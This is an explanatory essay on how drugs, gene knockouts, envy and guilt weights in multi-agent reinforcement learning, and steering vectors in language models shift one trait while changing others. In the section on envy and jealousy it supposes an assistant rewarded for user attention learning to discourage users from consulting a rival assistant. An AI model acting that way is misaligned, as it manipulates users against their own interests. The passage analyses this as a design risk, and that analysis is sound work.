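Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, and patients have increasing trouble moving. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. Doctors prescribe them only to improve movement, so any change in personality is a side effect.

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, and their co-workers assessed 3,090 patients for four kinds of compulsive behaviour. The interviewers did not know which drugs each patient took. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the rates that the team presented at a conference:

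| | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four disorders | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

All four were two to just over three times as common among patients on agonists. This suggests that the drugs strengthen the pursuit of rewards in general, and that a patient's circumstances and tastes help determine which reward they pursue to excess. The change is especially surprising in these patients because, according to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, people with Parkinson's disease are typically cautious, punctual and inflexible, with little interest in novelty.

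The study looked at patients at one point in time and did not assign the drugs at random. Doctors may prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who have a higher risk of gambling problems anyway. The true rates may be higher than reported, because patients tend to deny or play down such behaviour. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulse control behaviour. It covered more behaviours, including excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication, and relied on patients' own answers.

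Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop delusional jealousy, a false certainty that their partner is unfaithful. *Othello syndrome in Parkinson's disease* (De Michele, Palmieri and colleagues, 2021) identified it in 11 of 153 consecutive patients. *Delusional Jealousy (Othello Syndrome) in 67 Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (Kataoka and Sugie, 2018) reviewed published cases and linked the delusion to medication, usually a dopamine agonist, in 25 of the 26 patients for whom a link could be assessed. Most of the patients could still think clearly when the delusion began. *Othello Syndrome Secondary to Ropinirole* (Pal, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes a 42-year-old man with no psychiatric history who became delusionally jealous on the agonist ropinirole and recovered completely when his doctors lowered the dose.

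These cases show that a drug can bring on intense jealousy in someone who was not known for it, but they do not show that the brain controls jealousy separately from other traits. Of the 47 patients whose other symptoms Kataoka and Sugie could check, 42 had another psychiatric disorder, and about half of all 67 patients had persecutory or other paranoid delusions. The common problem may be a tendency to read too much into events, including a partner's behaviour. The cases also do not show that reducing dopamine would make an ordinarily jealous person less jealous.

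### The dispute over oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain, once looked like the best candidate for a chemical that controls one social trait. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who inhaled it trusted strangers with more money.

In 2009 Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found that oxytocin could also strengthen unpleasant emotions. Their volunteers inhaled oxytocin or a placebo and played a game of chance against an opponent who was in fact fictitious. As *Oxytocin and the Biopsychology of Performance in Team Sports* describes, people on oxytocin reported more envy when the opponent won more money than they did, and more gloating when the opponent did worse. If oxytocin raises both trust and envy, an AI designer who copied its role in the brain could not increase trust without also increasing envy.

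One proposed explanation is that oxytocin makes social information more noticeable, whatever feelings it then arouses. A friendly stranger would seem friendlier and a rival more irritating. This would be vertical pleiotropy, because one change in attention would lead to many changes in emotion. But *Frequency-Tagging EEG of Superimposed Social and Non-Social Visual Stimulation Streams* found no evidence that oxytocin enhanced the brain's response to social images when people watched them overlapping with non-social ones.

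The effects may be less solid than the early papers suggested. Several teams failed to replicate oxytocin's effect on trust, and in 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues found no overall effect in a registered replication with several hundred people. The findings of increased envy and gloating date from the same period and deserve similar caution. *The role of oxytocin on self‐serving lying* points out that many oxytocin studies had too few participants, that journals may have published mainly the positive results, and that nobody is sure how much of an inhaled dose reaches the brain. If little of it does, some of the contradictory findings may be due to chance rather than to personality or context.

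Better-designed studies can still find effects. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, a registered trial with 180 adults, found that inhaled oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm but not about accidents, so here too more than one emotion changed. Oxytocin also made people less willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. Vasopressin, a closely related hormone, had neither effect. Oxytocin and serotonin, though very different chemicals, both seem able to make people more reluctant to cause harm.

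Some researchers hope to use oxytocin to reduce jealousy. *Neural and Molecular Contributions to Pathological Jealousy and a Potential Therapeutic Role* cites experiments in which it made people find their partner's face more attractive, and made men in relationships keep further away from an attractive woman they did not know. Someone whose partner took oxytocin might therefore have less reason to be jealous, but these experiments don't show whether it makes the person taking it less jealous. The finding on envy suggests it could make that person more jealous.

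### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Animal experiments avoid the uncertainty about nasal sprays. Prairie voles form long-lasting pairs, and *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* summarises decades of evidence that oxytocin helps them do so. Oxytocin infused into a female's brain made her prefer a familiar male to a stranger, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens were more affectionate toward their partners, but also took more care of unfamiliar pups.

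In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without working oxytocin receptors, and both males and females still formed pair bonds. This may be consistent with the earlier work, because a drug blocks the signal in a brain that developed with it, whereas these voles never had the signal and other systems may have taken over during development. Vasopressin is one possibility, since blocking its receptors can also prevent males from forming a preference for their partner.

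Removing the oxytocin receptor left the pair bond it was expected to destroy largely intact, but changed how the animals behaved toward strangers. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that females without the receptor were less sociable when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, while males without it were more sociable toward unfamiliar females. The females' affection for a partner still grew as usual.

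A designer of a brain-like AI can likewise remove a drive before training or suppress it afterwards. If the drive is missing from the start, the AI may learn to produce the same behaviour in another way. If it is suppressed later, the AI still has to work with habits and concepts that the drive helped shape. Measuring the effects of one kind of edit may therefore be of little help in predicting the effects of the other.

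### How much do dose, baseline and context explain?

The simplest reason a drug affects people differently is that they receive different amounts. In the 2015 experiment, everyone on citalopram took the same pill, so the dose ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 mg per kilogram and was higher for lighter people. Crockett and colleagues found that harm aversion increased more at higher effective doses, both for harm to the volunteers themselves and for harm to strangers. A bigger dose therefore strengthened the cross-effect as well as the intended one. Lowering the dose can remove a side effect and keep the benefit only if the side effect requires a higher dose than the benefit does, as may have been the case for the man on ropinirole.

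A drug's effect also depends on what the person was like before taking it. Weintraub's team found that a family history of gambling problems roughly doubled the odds of a compulsive disorder, according to MDedge. In the trial *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, escitalopram had no major direct effect on neuroticism in healthy relatives of depressed patients. None of them had a high score at the start, so perhaps there was little to reduce. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* found that a stimulant's effect on learning depended on how well people had performed without it. The matrix's entries therefore change with a person's existing traits, and an average over many people may not describe any of them.

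Context can even reverse the direction of an effect. Doya and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating serotonin neurons made mice move less in an open space but struggle more when held up by the tail.

These explanations are plausible but easy to overuse. A researcher who finds no overall effect can reanalyze the data by sex, empathy, anxiety or situation. If the drug does nothing and the researcher makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* lists conflicting results, including more envy and, among people with borderline personality disorder, less cooperation. It concludes that the effects depend on person and context. That may be true, but it predicts little unless researchers specify in advance who should respond and how. Even the finding that citalopram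 affected empathetic people more strongly came from only 24 volunteers.

The effect of treatment length is easier to test. A single dose of citalopram made people more averse to harm, but Langley and colleagues found no change in moral judgement after more than three weeks on escitalopram, a close relative. The two results are not directly comparable because the tests differed. However, Langley and colleagues also cite an analysis in which serotonin levels fell during the first week of treatment and rose over the next two, as the brain adapted to the drug. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, with 64 volunteers, found less learning from punishment, whereas the studies that Mkrtchian and colleagues combined pointed on average to more.

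AI developers could settle many of these questions more easily than doctors can. They could test identical copies of a system at a hundred doses and in a thousand situations, resetting them after each test. They would still need to let the copies keep learning for a long time, because the later effects can differ from the initial ones. When researchers stimulated serotonin neurons in mice, the animals at first moved less, but after three weeks of repeated stimulation they moved more than before, and the increase persisted.

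## What is lost when envy is removed from learning agents?

Researchers can change a single number in a simulated agent's reward function, which neither breeding nor drugs allow in animals. Several teams have given reinforcement learning agents an explicit penalty for having less than others, a simple form of envy. Removing the penalty can leave a group with no agents that punish greed. But how much is lost depends heavily on the game, and in some games the group does better without envy.

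### The envy and guilt formula

The penalty comes from economics. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people will pay to punish someone who benefits from a group effort without contributing. They proposed that some people care about equity as well as money. For two people, the formula is:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other)

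An agent that is ahead of another counts as behind by zero, and vice versa. In larger groups, the formula averages the gaps over all the other members. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two terms as "reductionist models" of envy (α) and guilt (β). The names are shorthand, and an agent with these weights need not feel anything.

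Suppose two agents have payoffs of 2 and 6, and both have an envy weight of 0.5 and a guilt weight of 0.2. The poorer agent's utility is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, and the richer agent's is 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.2.

Now the poorer agent can give up 1 of its own payoff to destroy 4 of the richer agent's. If it does, the payoffs become 1 and 2, and its utility rises from 0 to 0.5, so punishing is worthwhile. The richer agent's utility falls to 1.8. If the richer agent can predict this, it does better to hand over 1 in advance, which makes the payoffs 3 and 5 and its own utility 4.6. The poorer agent's utility is then 2. Punishing would reduce that to 1.8, so it doesn't punish.

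If envy is zero, the poorer agent's utility is 2 when it does nothing and 1 when it punishes. It no longer has a reason to punish, so the richer agent can safely keep all 6. Guilt doesn't make the richer agent share, because giving away 1 would lower its utility from 5.2 to 4.6. Removing envy has therefore made the split less fair, even though the guilt weight is unchanged. People also punish at their own expense when they reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and volunteers on citalopram rejected such offers less often.

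### An orchard and a river

Hughes and colleagues built the formula into reinforcement learning agents. Groups of five moved around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. They could also fine one another with a beam that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from the agent it hit.

In a game called Harvest, the agents share an orchard where apples grow back faster if there are more apples nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, it never recovers, so they cooperate by limiting how much they pick. In another game, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents cooperate by leaving the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which brings them no reward.

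The original formula compares final payoffs, but these agents eat at different times over a long game. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades:

new total = decay × old total + latest reward

With a decay of 0.9, for example, an apple eaten ten steps ago adds only 0.35 to the total. Every agent could see all the totals, and the envy and guilt terms compared them at each step. The two weights helped in different games:

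| | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five | No improvement |
| Guilt | Small improvement when all five had it | Large improvement, but most of the group needed it |

One envious agent was enough in Harvest because it policed the others. When an agent over-harvested and earned more than the others, the envious agent fined it. Without fines, the harm from stripping the orchard comes much later and falls on everyone, so an agent has trouble learning not to over-harvest. Effective policing did not develop when the researchers delayed the envy penalty. Groups with neither weight failed in both games, so removing envy from the agents in a well-policed orchard would probably bring back the over-harvesting.

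Fines were less useful in Cleanup, because punishing an agent for eating does not make cleaning more attractive. A guilty agent can reduce its own penalty by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. Guilt alone was enough to get the water cleaned, although Byrnes once guessed that a sense of fairness might develop from the same reactions as jealousy. However, selfish agents could exploit guilty ones.

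Envy also had drawbacks. The policed groups in Harvest lost huge numbers of points to fines. In a separate test, two agents were in different rooms, and one started with twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples and the richer agent had done nothing wrong. The envy weight that protected the orchard also produced something close to spite, so setting it to zero removes both the protection and that behavior.

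### When envy does more harm than good

Envy failed in a more recent version of Harvest. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used a newer learning algorithm and groups of seven. When all the agents had the envy and guilt terms and could see one another's rewards, they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and their combined score was −1,935. Agents with a weaker envy weight kept harvesting.

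Simple benevolence, a reward that rises with the others' average, worked much better. Benevolent agents collected at least twice as many apples as agents with no social reward. But when they could see one another's rewards, nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

The contrast with the 2018 results may come from the learning algorithm, the map or the chosen weights. The number of envious agents may also matter, since every agent here was envious, whereas Hughes and colleagues needed only one envious agent. Mohamed and colleagues found that combining envy and guilt worked less well in larger groups because each agent had more others to fall behind.

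Guilt also caused trouble in Cleanup, where agents with a strong guilt weight stopped eating. An agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though more apples were about to grow for the cleaner. In another version, each agent estimated the others' rewards from its own experience and added a forecast of what they would earn later. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they collected about 12% less than the most productive group, which consisted of benevolent agents. In that group, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

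The forecasts helped only when the agents could see the whole map. When each agent saw only its own surroundings, the forecasts produced false gaps, and cooperation collapsed.

Envious agents can also treat bad luck as unfairness. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with ten agents, half earning 0.5 points per apple and half earning 1.5. The poorer agents fell behind even when everyone behaved the same way. With the envy and guilt terms, the poorer agents stopped moving, and the richer agents took the remaining apples. Under a related reward for keeping everyone equal, the poorer agents targeted the richer ones with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

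Demir and colleagues solved this by measuring each agent's running total on a scale from its own lowest value to its own highest. This largely removed the incentive to attack, though the version they tested also changed how agents learned about one another's rewards. The new scale also changes what counts as fair, because an agent near the top of a low scale now seems to be doing as well as one near the top of a high scale. A permanent gap between them therefore no longer triggers envy.

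### Why separate weights do not give separate behaviours

A programmer can set the envy and guilt weights independently, for example envy to 5 and guilt to 0.05, or the reverse. But the agents' learned behaviour determines how often each weight matters. If strong guilt keeps a group level, nobody falls behind, so the envy weight has almost no effect. If the programmer then lowers guilt, some agents pull ahead, and the same envy weight leads to fines.

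The weights interact even in the two-agent example. After receiving 1, the poorer agent stopped punishing because another attack would have put it ahead, which guilt made slightly unpleasant. With a guilt weight of zero, it would have been indifferent between attacking again and stopping. The entries in a cross-effect matrix for these agents therefore depend on the current weights.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, came close to measuring such a matrix. They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and separately varied altruism, the weight on the other agent's reward, and a preference for equal rewards:

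| | More altruism | Stronger preference for equality |
|---|---|---|
| Total cleaning | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Even division of cleaning | Rises, then collapses at the extreme | Rises |
| Equality of rewards | Collapses at the extreme | Rises |

With this pattern, a designer could use altruism to get enough cleaning done, then use the preference for equality to share out the work without changing the total. But Wei and colleagues held one setting fixed while they varied the other, so the table may not hold for other combinations. The pattern also did not carry over to Harvest, where altruism prevented over-harvesting but the preference for equality made no significant difference except at an extreme value, and even then did not solve the problem.

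A social weight can also affect a trait that seems unrelated to it, such as caution. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* by Mehta and Shah (2026), agents chose between a safe payoff and a gamble for themselves and a partner. A guilt term, different from Fehr and Schmidt's, subtracted points when a gamble left the partner with less than its average payoff. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 1.118 increased safe choices from 10% to 46% and reduced the pair's total score from 22.7 to 18.4. The task tied the two traits together, because agents could avoid this kind of guilt only by not gambling. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, and the human estimate behind the 1.118 weight was far from significant (p = 0.44).

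Expectations matter as well. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 4 each if both do and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Both also add half of the other's payoff to their own utility:

| | Other cooperates | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from cooperating | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Utility from not cooperating | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

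Each agent does best by copying what it expects the other to do. Two pairs with identical weights could therefore settle into opposite habits, one always cooperating and the other never. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, proves that this can also happen when each player knows only its own altruism, provided fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. A designer who increased altruism might see no change in a pair whose agents expected each other not to cooperate.

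### The effect of the rest of the group

The same preference can lead to different behaviour depending on the other agents in the group. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest in groups of five. Each agent had a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° counted only the agent's own reward, 45° was an equal division, and 90° gave everything to the others.

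All-altruist populations collected 1,553 apple points in Harvest, compared with 588 for selfish populations, but they scored only 0.29 on a measure of equality where 1 means equal shares. Some agents have to eat the apples even when all of them are altruists. A few specialised in taking these rewards, while most served the group.

The median agent earned more in populations with a range of targets than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). McKee and colleagues credit the variety, but the average level of altruism also differed between the two kinds of population. The uniform populations were at 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed ones averaged between 15° and 75°. At 45°, the only average that both kinds shared, mixed populations collected somewhat more in Harvest (764 against 666), and both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup. Much of the apparent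 benefit of variety may therefore come from having a high average without making everyone a complete altruist.

### Sharing a partner's distress

Some recent agents have a social reward with no comparison in it, and so no envy to remove. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* by Yoshida and Man (2025), each agent tries to keep its own energy at a healthy level. One agent can reach food, and its partner cannot. The researchers coupled the two by adding half of the partner's energy problem to the first agent's own:

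total problem = own problem + 0.5 × partner's problem

The agent is rewarded for reducing this total. The partner's distress can only increase the total, as in Byrnes's proposal to keep the friend-or-enemy parameter positive.

Seeing its partner's energy did not lead an agent to help if it lacked the coupling. Agents with the coupling but no view of their partner's energy passed food indiscriminately. Agents with both were more selective, giving food when the partner's energy was low. Empathy, which looks like one trait, therefore depended on both a motive (the coupling) and knowledge (the view of the partner's energy), which the researchers could switch on and off separately.

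Yoshida and Man also had agents infer a partner's state from its outward expressions, using a decoder that each agent trained on its own states, much like the predictor in Byrnes's theory. In one environment, agents with both the coupling and the decoded information kept the pair alive for an average of 2,812 steps, but only 1,182 if the decoder was untrained. Poor emotion recognition weakened the agents' helping even though their motive was intact. Byrnes fears that removing spite would cause this kind of damage.

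The strength of the coupling does not determine how much an agent helps. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a simpler agent by hand and varied its coupling weight from 0 to 1. To help, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. It did so at every tested weight from 0.25 upwards when moving and staying alive used little energy, but not at any weight when they used more.

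These experiments do not show that a group can manage without envy. In most of them the partner could not act, so it could not take advantage of the helper. In the one environment where both agents could move and gather food, both had the coupling.

### Envy, rivalry and jealousy

The formula covers only envy over resources, which requires two parties and a difference between what they have. Sexual or social jealousy usually involves three parties: the jealous person, someone they are attached to, and a rival who might take that person away. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have delusional jealousy of this kind. No term in the formula represents a relationship, so setting α to zero would not necessarily prevent such jealousy.

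An assistant that earns reward whenever its user talks to it might learn to discourage the user from consulting another assistant, because each such conversation reduces its reward. It would do this even if its envy weight were zero and it never compared its total reward with the rival's. To reduce this behaviour, a designer would have to change how the assistant values the user's attention, which could also make it less attentive.

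Competitiveness also differs from envy. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines a competitive person as one who tries to maximise the difference between their own outcome and other people's. An envious agent has no further reason to attack once it has caught up, but a competitive one wants to keep pulling ahead. The formula represents this desire as a negative guilt weight, so removing envy would leave part of the rivalry in place.

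### Could something else enforce fairness?

Guilt and altruism can make agents cooperate, but they do not protect a group from a selfish newcomer. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents rarely punish free riders. If a designer removes envy, some other mechanism may have to punish them.

One option is to change the payoffs by agreement. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies agents that exchange a fixed share of their rewards, and looks for the largest share each can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. In the cooperation game above, without altruism, an agent that keeps a share k gets 4 by cooperating with a cooperator and 5k by exploiting one, so it cooperates if k is below 0.8. Against an agent that does not cooperate, it gets 5(1 − k) by cooperating and 2 otherwise, so it cooperates if k is below 0.6. Two entirely selfish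 agents would therefore cooperate whatever they expected of each other if each gave away more than 40%, though they would still need a way to enforce the agreement.

Demir and colleagues mention several alternatives from earlier work, including formal contracts that transfer rewards from agents that break them to agents that keep them, rewards that agents give one another directly, and training agents to disapprove of what others would disapprove of. Mohamed and colleagues tried a ledger that records which agent has been ahead across many games and discounts that agent's further gains. In a game where some agents must give up reward to open a door for the rest, the ledger spread this loss among the agents. But they had no way to agree on whose turn it was, and the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total.

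A designer could also keep the policing without the envy by rewarding an agent for fining anyone who takes the last apples in an area. Such an agent would have no reason to attack a richer neighbour who had left enough apples for more to grow. But the designer would have to define every offence in advance, whereas an envious agent needs only each agent's total. An agent that earned points for each fine would also benefit from more offences, and might learn to encourage them.

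## Can a steering vector shift one trait in a language model?

Researchers can change a language model's internal activity while it runs, so they can shift one trait directly and see how the others change. A steering vector usually shifts the trait it targets, but it often shifts other traits too, sometimes by just as much. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the vectors geometrically independent of one another, which has helped much less than one might expect.

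### Building and applying a vector

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's activity for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Steering changes that list partway through:

1. Collect two sets of text, one high in the trait and one low. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used 5,000 examples of each for every Big Five trait.
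2. Run the model on both sets, record its activity at one layer, and average each set separately.
3. Subtract the low average from the high average. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model answers a new question, add a multiple of v to its activity, h, at that layer.

new h = h + α × v

The designer sets α, which strengthens the trait when positive and weakens it when negative. If the high average is (2, 5, 1) and the low average is (1, 5, 3), then v is (1, 0, −2), and an α of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the third. The second number doesn't change because it is the same in both averages. The vector includes any difference between the two sets of text, whether or not it belongs to the trait.

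Other teams use different text. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's answers to the same questions under opposite instructions, a procedure from Anthropic's persona vectors paper. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) uses 500 short first-person statements on each side, such as "I like to see the best in others."

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. When Feng and colleagues steered a model toward carelessness at its 20th layer, it scored 84.4 out of 100 for that trait, compared with 3.6 to 17.5 at the four other layers they tried. Strength also matters, because steering any model too strongly turns its answers into gibberish. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues chose the highest steering strength (α) that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more on a scale from 1 to 5.

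Within that limit, steering vectors control the target trait well. Blas and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the trait rose roughly in proportion to α. In 11 of them, the vectors changed answers to open-ended questions more effectively than an established prompting method. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared several ways of intervening in small Llama models, and only adding a vector reliably raised and lowered all five traits.

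### Making vectors independent

Two steering vectors can point in similar directions, in which case adding one partly adds the other. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching entries of a and b. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6.

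Orthogonalisation removes the overlap. The simplest version, Gram–Schmidt, keeps a unchanged and subtracts from b the part that lies along a. Here it subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to a. The result depends on which vector comes first, because only the later ones change. A symmetric version avoids this by adjusting all the vectors together, each as little as possible.

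If traits interfere because their vectors overlap, this should stop the interference. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the idea on two models with 8 billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral. They built a vector for each of the Big Five with the 2025 method and compared the originals with five treated versions:

| Treatment | Largest remaining cosine (Llama) | Share of the original signal kept |
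|---|---|---|
| None | Substantial overlap | All |
| Symmetric, intended to be mild | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Gram–Schmidt, one vector at a time | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Selective: remove only overlaps above 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Partial: halve overlaps above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Full symmetric | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The researchers steered each model up and then down on one trait while it answered interview questions adapted from a personality questionnaire. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. Each result is the rating when the model was steered up minus the rating when it was steered down, so the largest possible change is 4 points.

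In Llama, the untreated openness vector moved openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. The side effect was larger than the intended effect. Full symmetric orthogonalisation changed these figures only to 2.9 and −3.0. The complete results for Llama after that treatment form a cross-effect matrix, with a column for each vector:

| Change in | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
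|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | **2.89** | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | **3.00** | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | **3.67** | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | **3.25** |

On average, a vector moved its own trait by 3.1 points and each of the others by 2.2. Most of the effects follow one pattern, in which the model's openness, conscientiousness, sociability, kindness and calmness rise or fall together. Bhandari and colleagues describe this as movement along a broader social axis.

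The matrix is invertible, so in principle a designer could mix the vectors to change openness alone. If the effects add up, raising openness by 2.9 with everything else fixed takes about 1.0 of the openness vector, 1.2 of conscientiousness, 0.5 of extraversion, 0.1 of agreeableness and 2.1 of neuroticism. The large amount of neuroticism cancels the calm and kindness that the other vectors add. If the researchers used the same strength for all five vectors, the combined vector is about 2.7 times as long as the openness vector alone. The original method already used strengths close to the point where fluency suffers, so a vector that long would probably garble the text.

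The figures are also too rough for such a recipe. Every number in the openness column is a multiple of a tenth, while the other columns contain multiples of a ninth or an eighth. These denominators match the number of questions that the standard 44-item questionnaire asks about each trait. The judge therefore seems to have rated all five traits from the same eight to ten answers about the steered trait. For example, it would have rated neuroticism after openness steering from answers about imagination and art.

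The treatment reduced fluency. In the earlier paper, untreated openness steering scored 5.0 for fluency when steering up and 3.8 when steering down. After treatment, these scores fell to about 4.4 and 2.8. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalisation removes shared components that fluent writing depends on. But the selective and partial treatments reduced fluency about as much as the full one, even though they left much of the overlap in place, so something else in the procedure may be responsible.

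Mistral had similar side effects. Its openness vector moved both openness and agreeableness by 3.3 points. After full orthogonalisation, it moved openness by 3.1 points and agreeableness by 2.8. Its neuroticism vector raised neuroticism by only 0.7 points before orthogonalisation and by about zero afterwards, but it lowered other traits by about a point.

Selective orthogonalisation produced the clearest single success. In Llama, the extraversion vector originally lowered neuroticism by 3.1. After the selective treatment, it changed neuroticism by only 0.13 and still changed extraversion by 2.75. But it also lowered conscientiousness by 1.75, compared with 0.38 after the full treatment. In Mistral, the vector still lowered neuroticism by 2.13 after the selective treatment. Each figure comes from eight answers, so the success in Llama could be luck.

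Gram–Schmidt reversed two of Llama's vectors, so that steering toward extraversion lowered it by 3.13. Subtracting overlaps can shorten a vector but can't reverse it, so the reversal probably comes from the numerical routine the researchers used, which can return a vector with its sign flipped. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about personality.

### Why right angles are not enough

Behaviour depends on what the later layers do with a push, and they need not keep perpendicular pushes separate. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, x and y, and the later layers turn them into two traits:

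openness = x + 0.8y

calmness = 0.8x + y

Two steering vectors can be at right angles and still shift the same traits. Suppose that, in a linear model, the vector (1, 0) raises openness by 1 and calmness by 0.8, while (0, 1) raises openness by 0.8 and calmness by 1. The vectors are at right angles, but the cosine between their effects is 0.98. Real layers are nonlinear, so the mixture of effects can also change with the prompt and the steering strength.

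Some changes in activity, by contrast, have almost no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from a linear approximation in which a small push v changes the output by J × v, where the matrix J describes the later layers. If J × n = 0 for some direction n, then v and v + n have the same effect. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same behaviour, and nobody can tell from behaviour alone which of them is the "real" openness vector.

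The angle between two vectors can therefore change without changing what they do. For example, the cosine between (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6. If the third entry has no effect on the output, changing the vectors to (1, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) makes them perpendicular, since their dot product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but their effects on behaviour overlap exactly as much as before.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two small models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector made a negligible average difference, about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. They also built a second version of each vector from the direction in which activity varied most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference in behaviour was at most about a quarter of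 a standard deviation.

The second result is less persuasive than the first. Two sentiment vectors pointing in broadly opposite directions produced the same sentiment, which is odd and may mean that neither had much effect. The mathematical argument also holds only for small pushes, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on others. Still, the result offers some hope for changing a single trait, because vectors with the same effect on that trait could have different side effects, and a designer could look for the one with the fewest.

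The entangled effects mostly follow the same pattern, and one likely cause is the text that models learn from. If writers usually describe anxious people as disorganised and unfriendly, a model trained on such text will associate those qualities. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for nervousness and carelessness overlapped, and suggest that text about anxiety often mentions lapses of attention or clumsiness. The examples used to build a vector can also mix traits. If most of the high-openness examples sound cheerful, subtracting the averages puts cheerfulness into the openness vector.

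Correlations between traits in people don't fully explain the links that appear under steering. Across people, the Big Five form two loose groups. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and extraverted people tend to be open. Blas and colleagues found that steering linked the traits in patterns that differ from these groups. This may be because the way people write about personality differs from how people are, or because steering adds links of its own.

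The judge may also account for part of the measured drop in neuroticism. It was trained on the same kind of text as the model it rates, and may rate someone who sounds curious and friendly as calm too. Feng and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. That is good evidence that the judge can recognise a trait, but it can't rule out this explanation, because people hold the same stereotypes.

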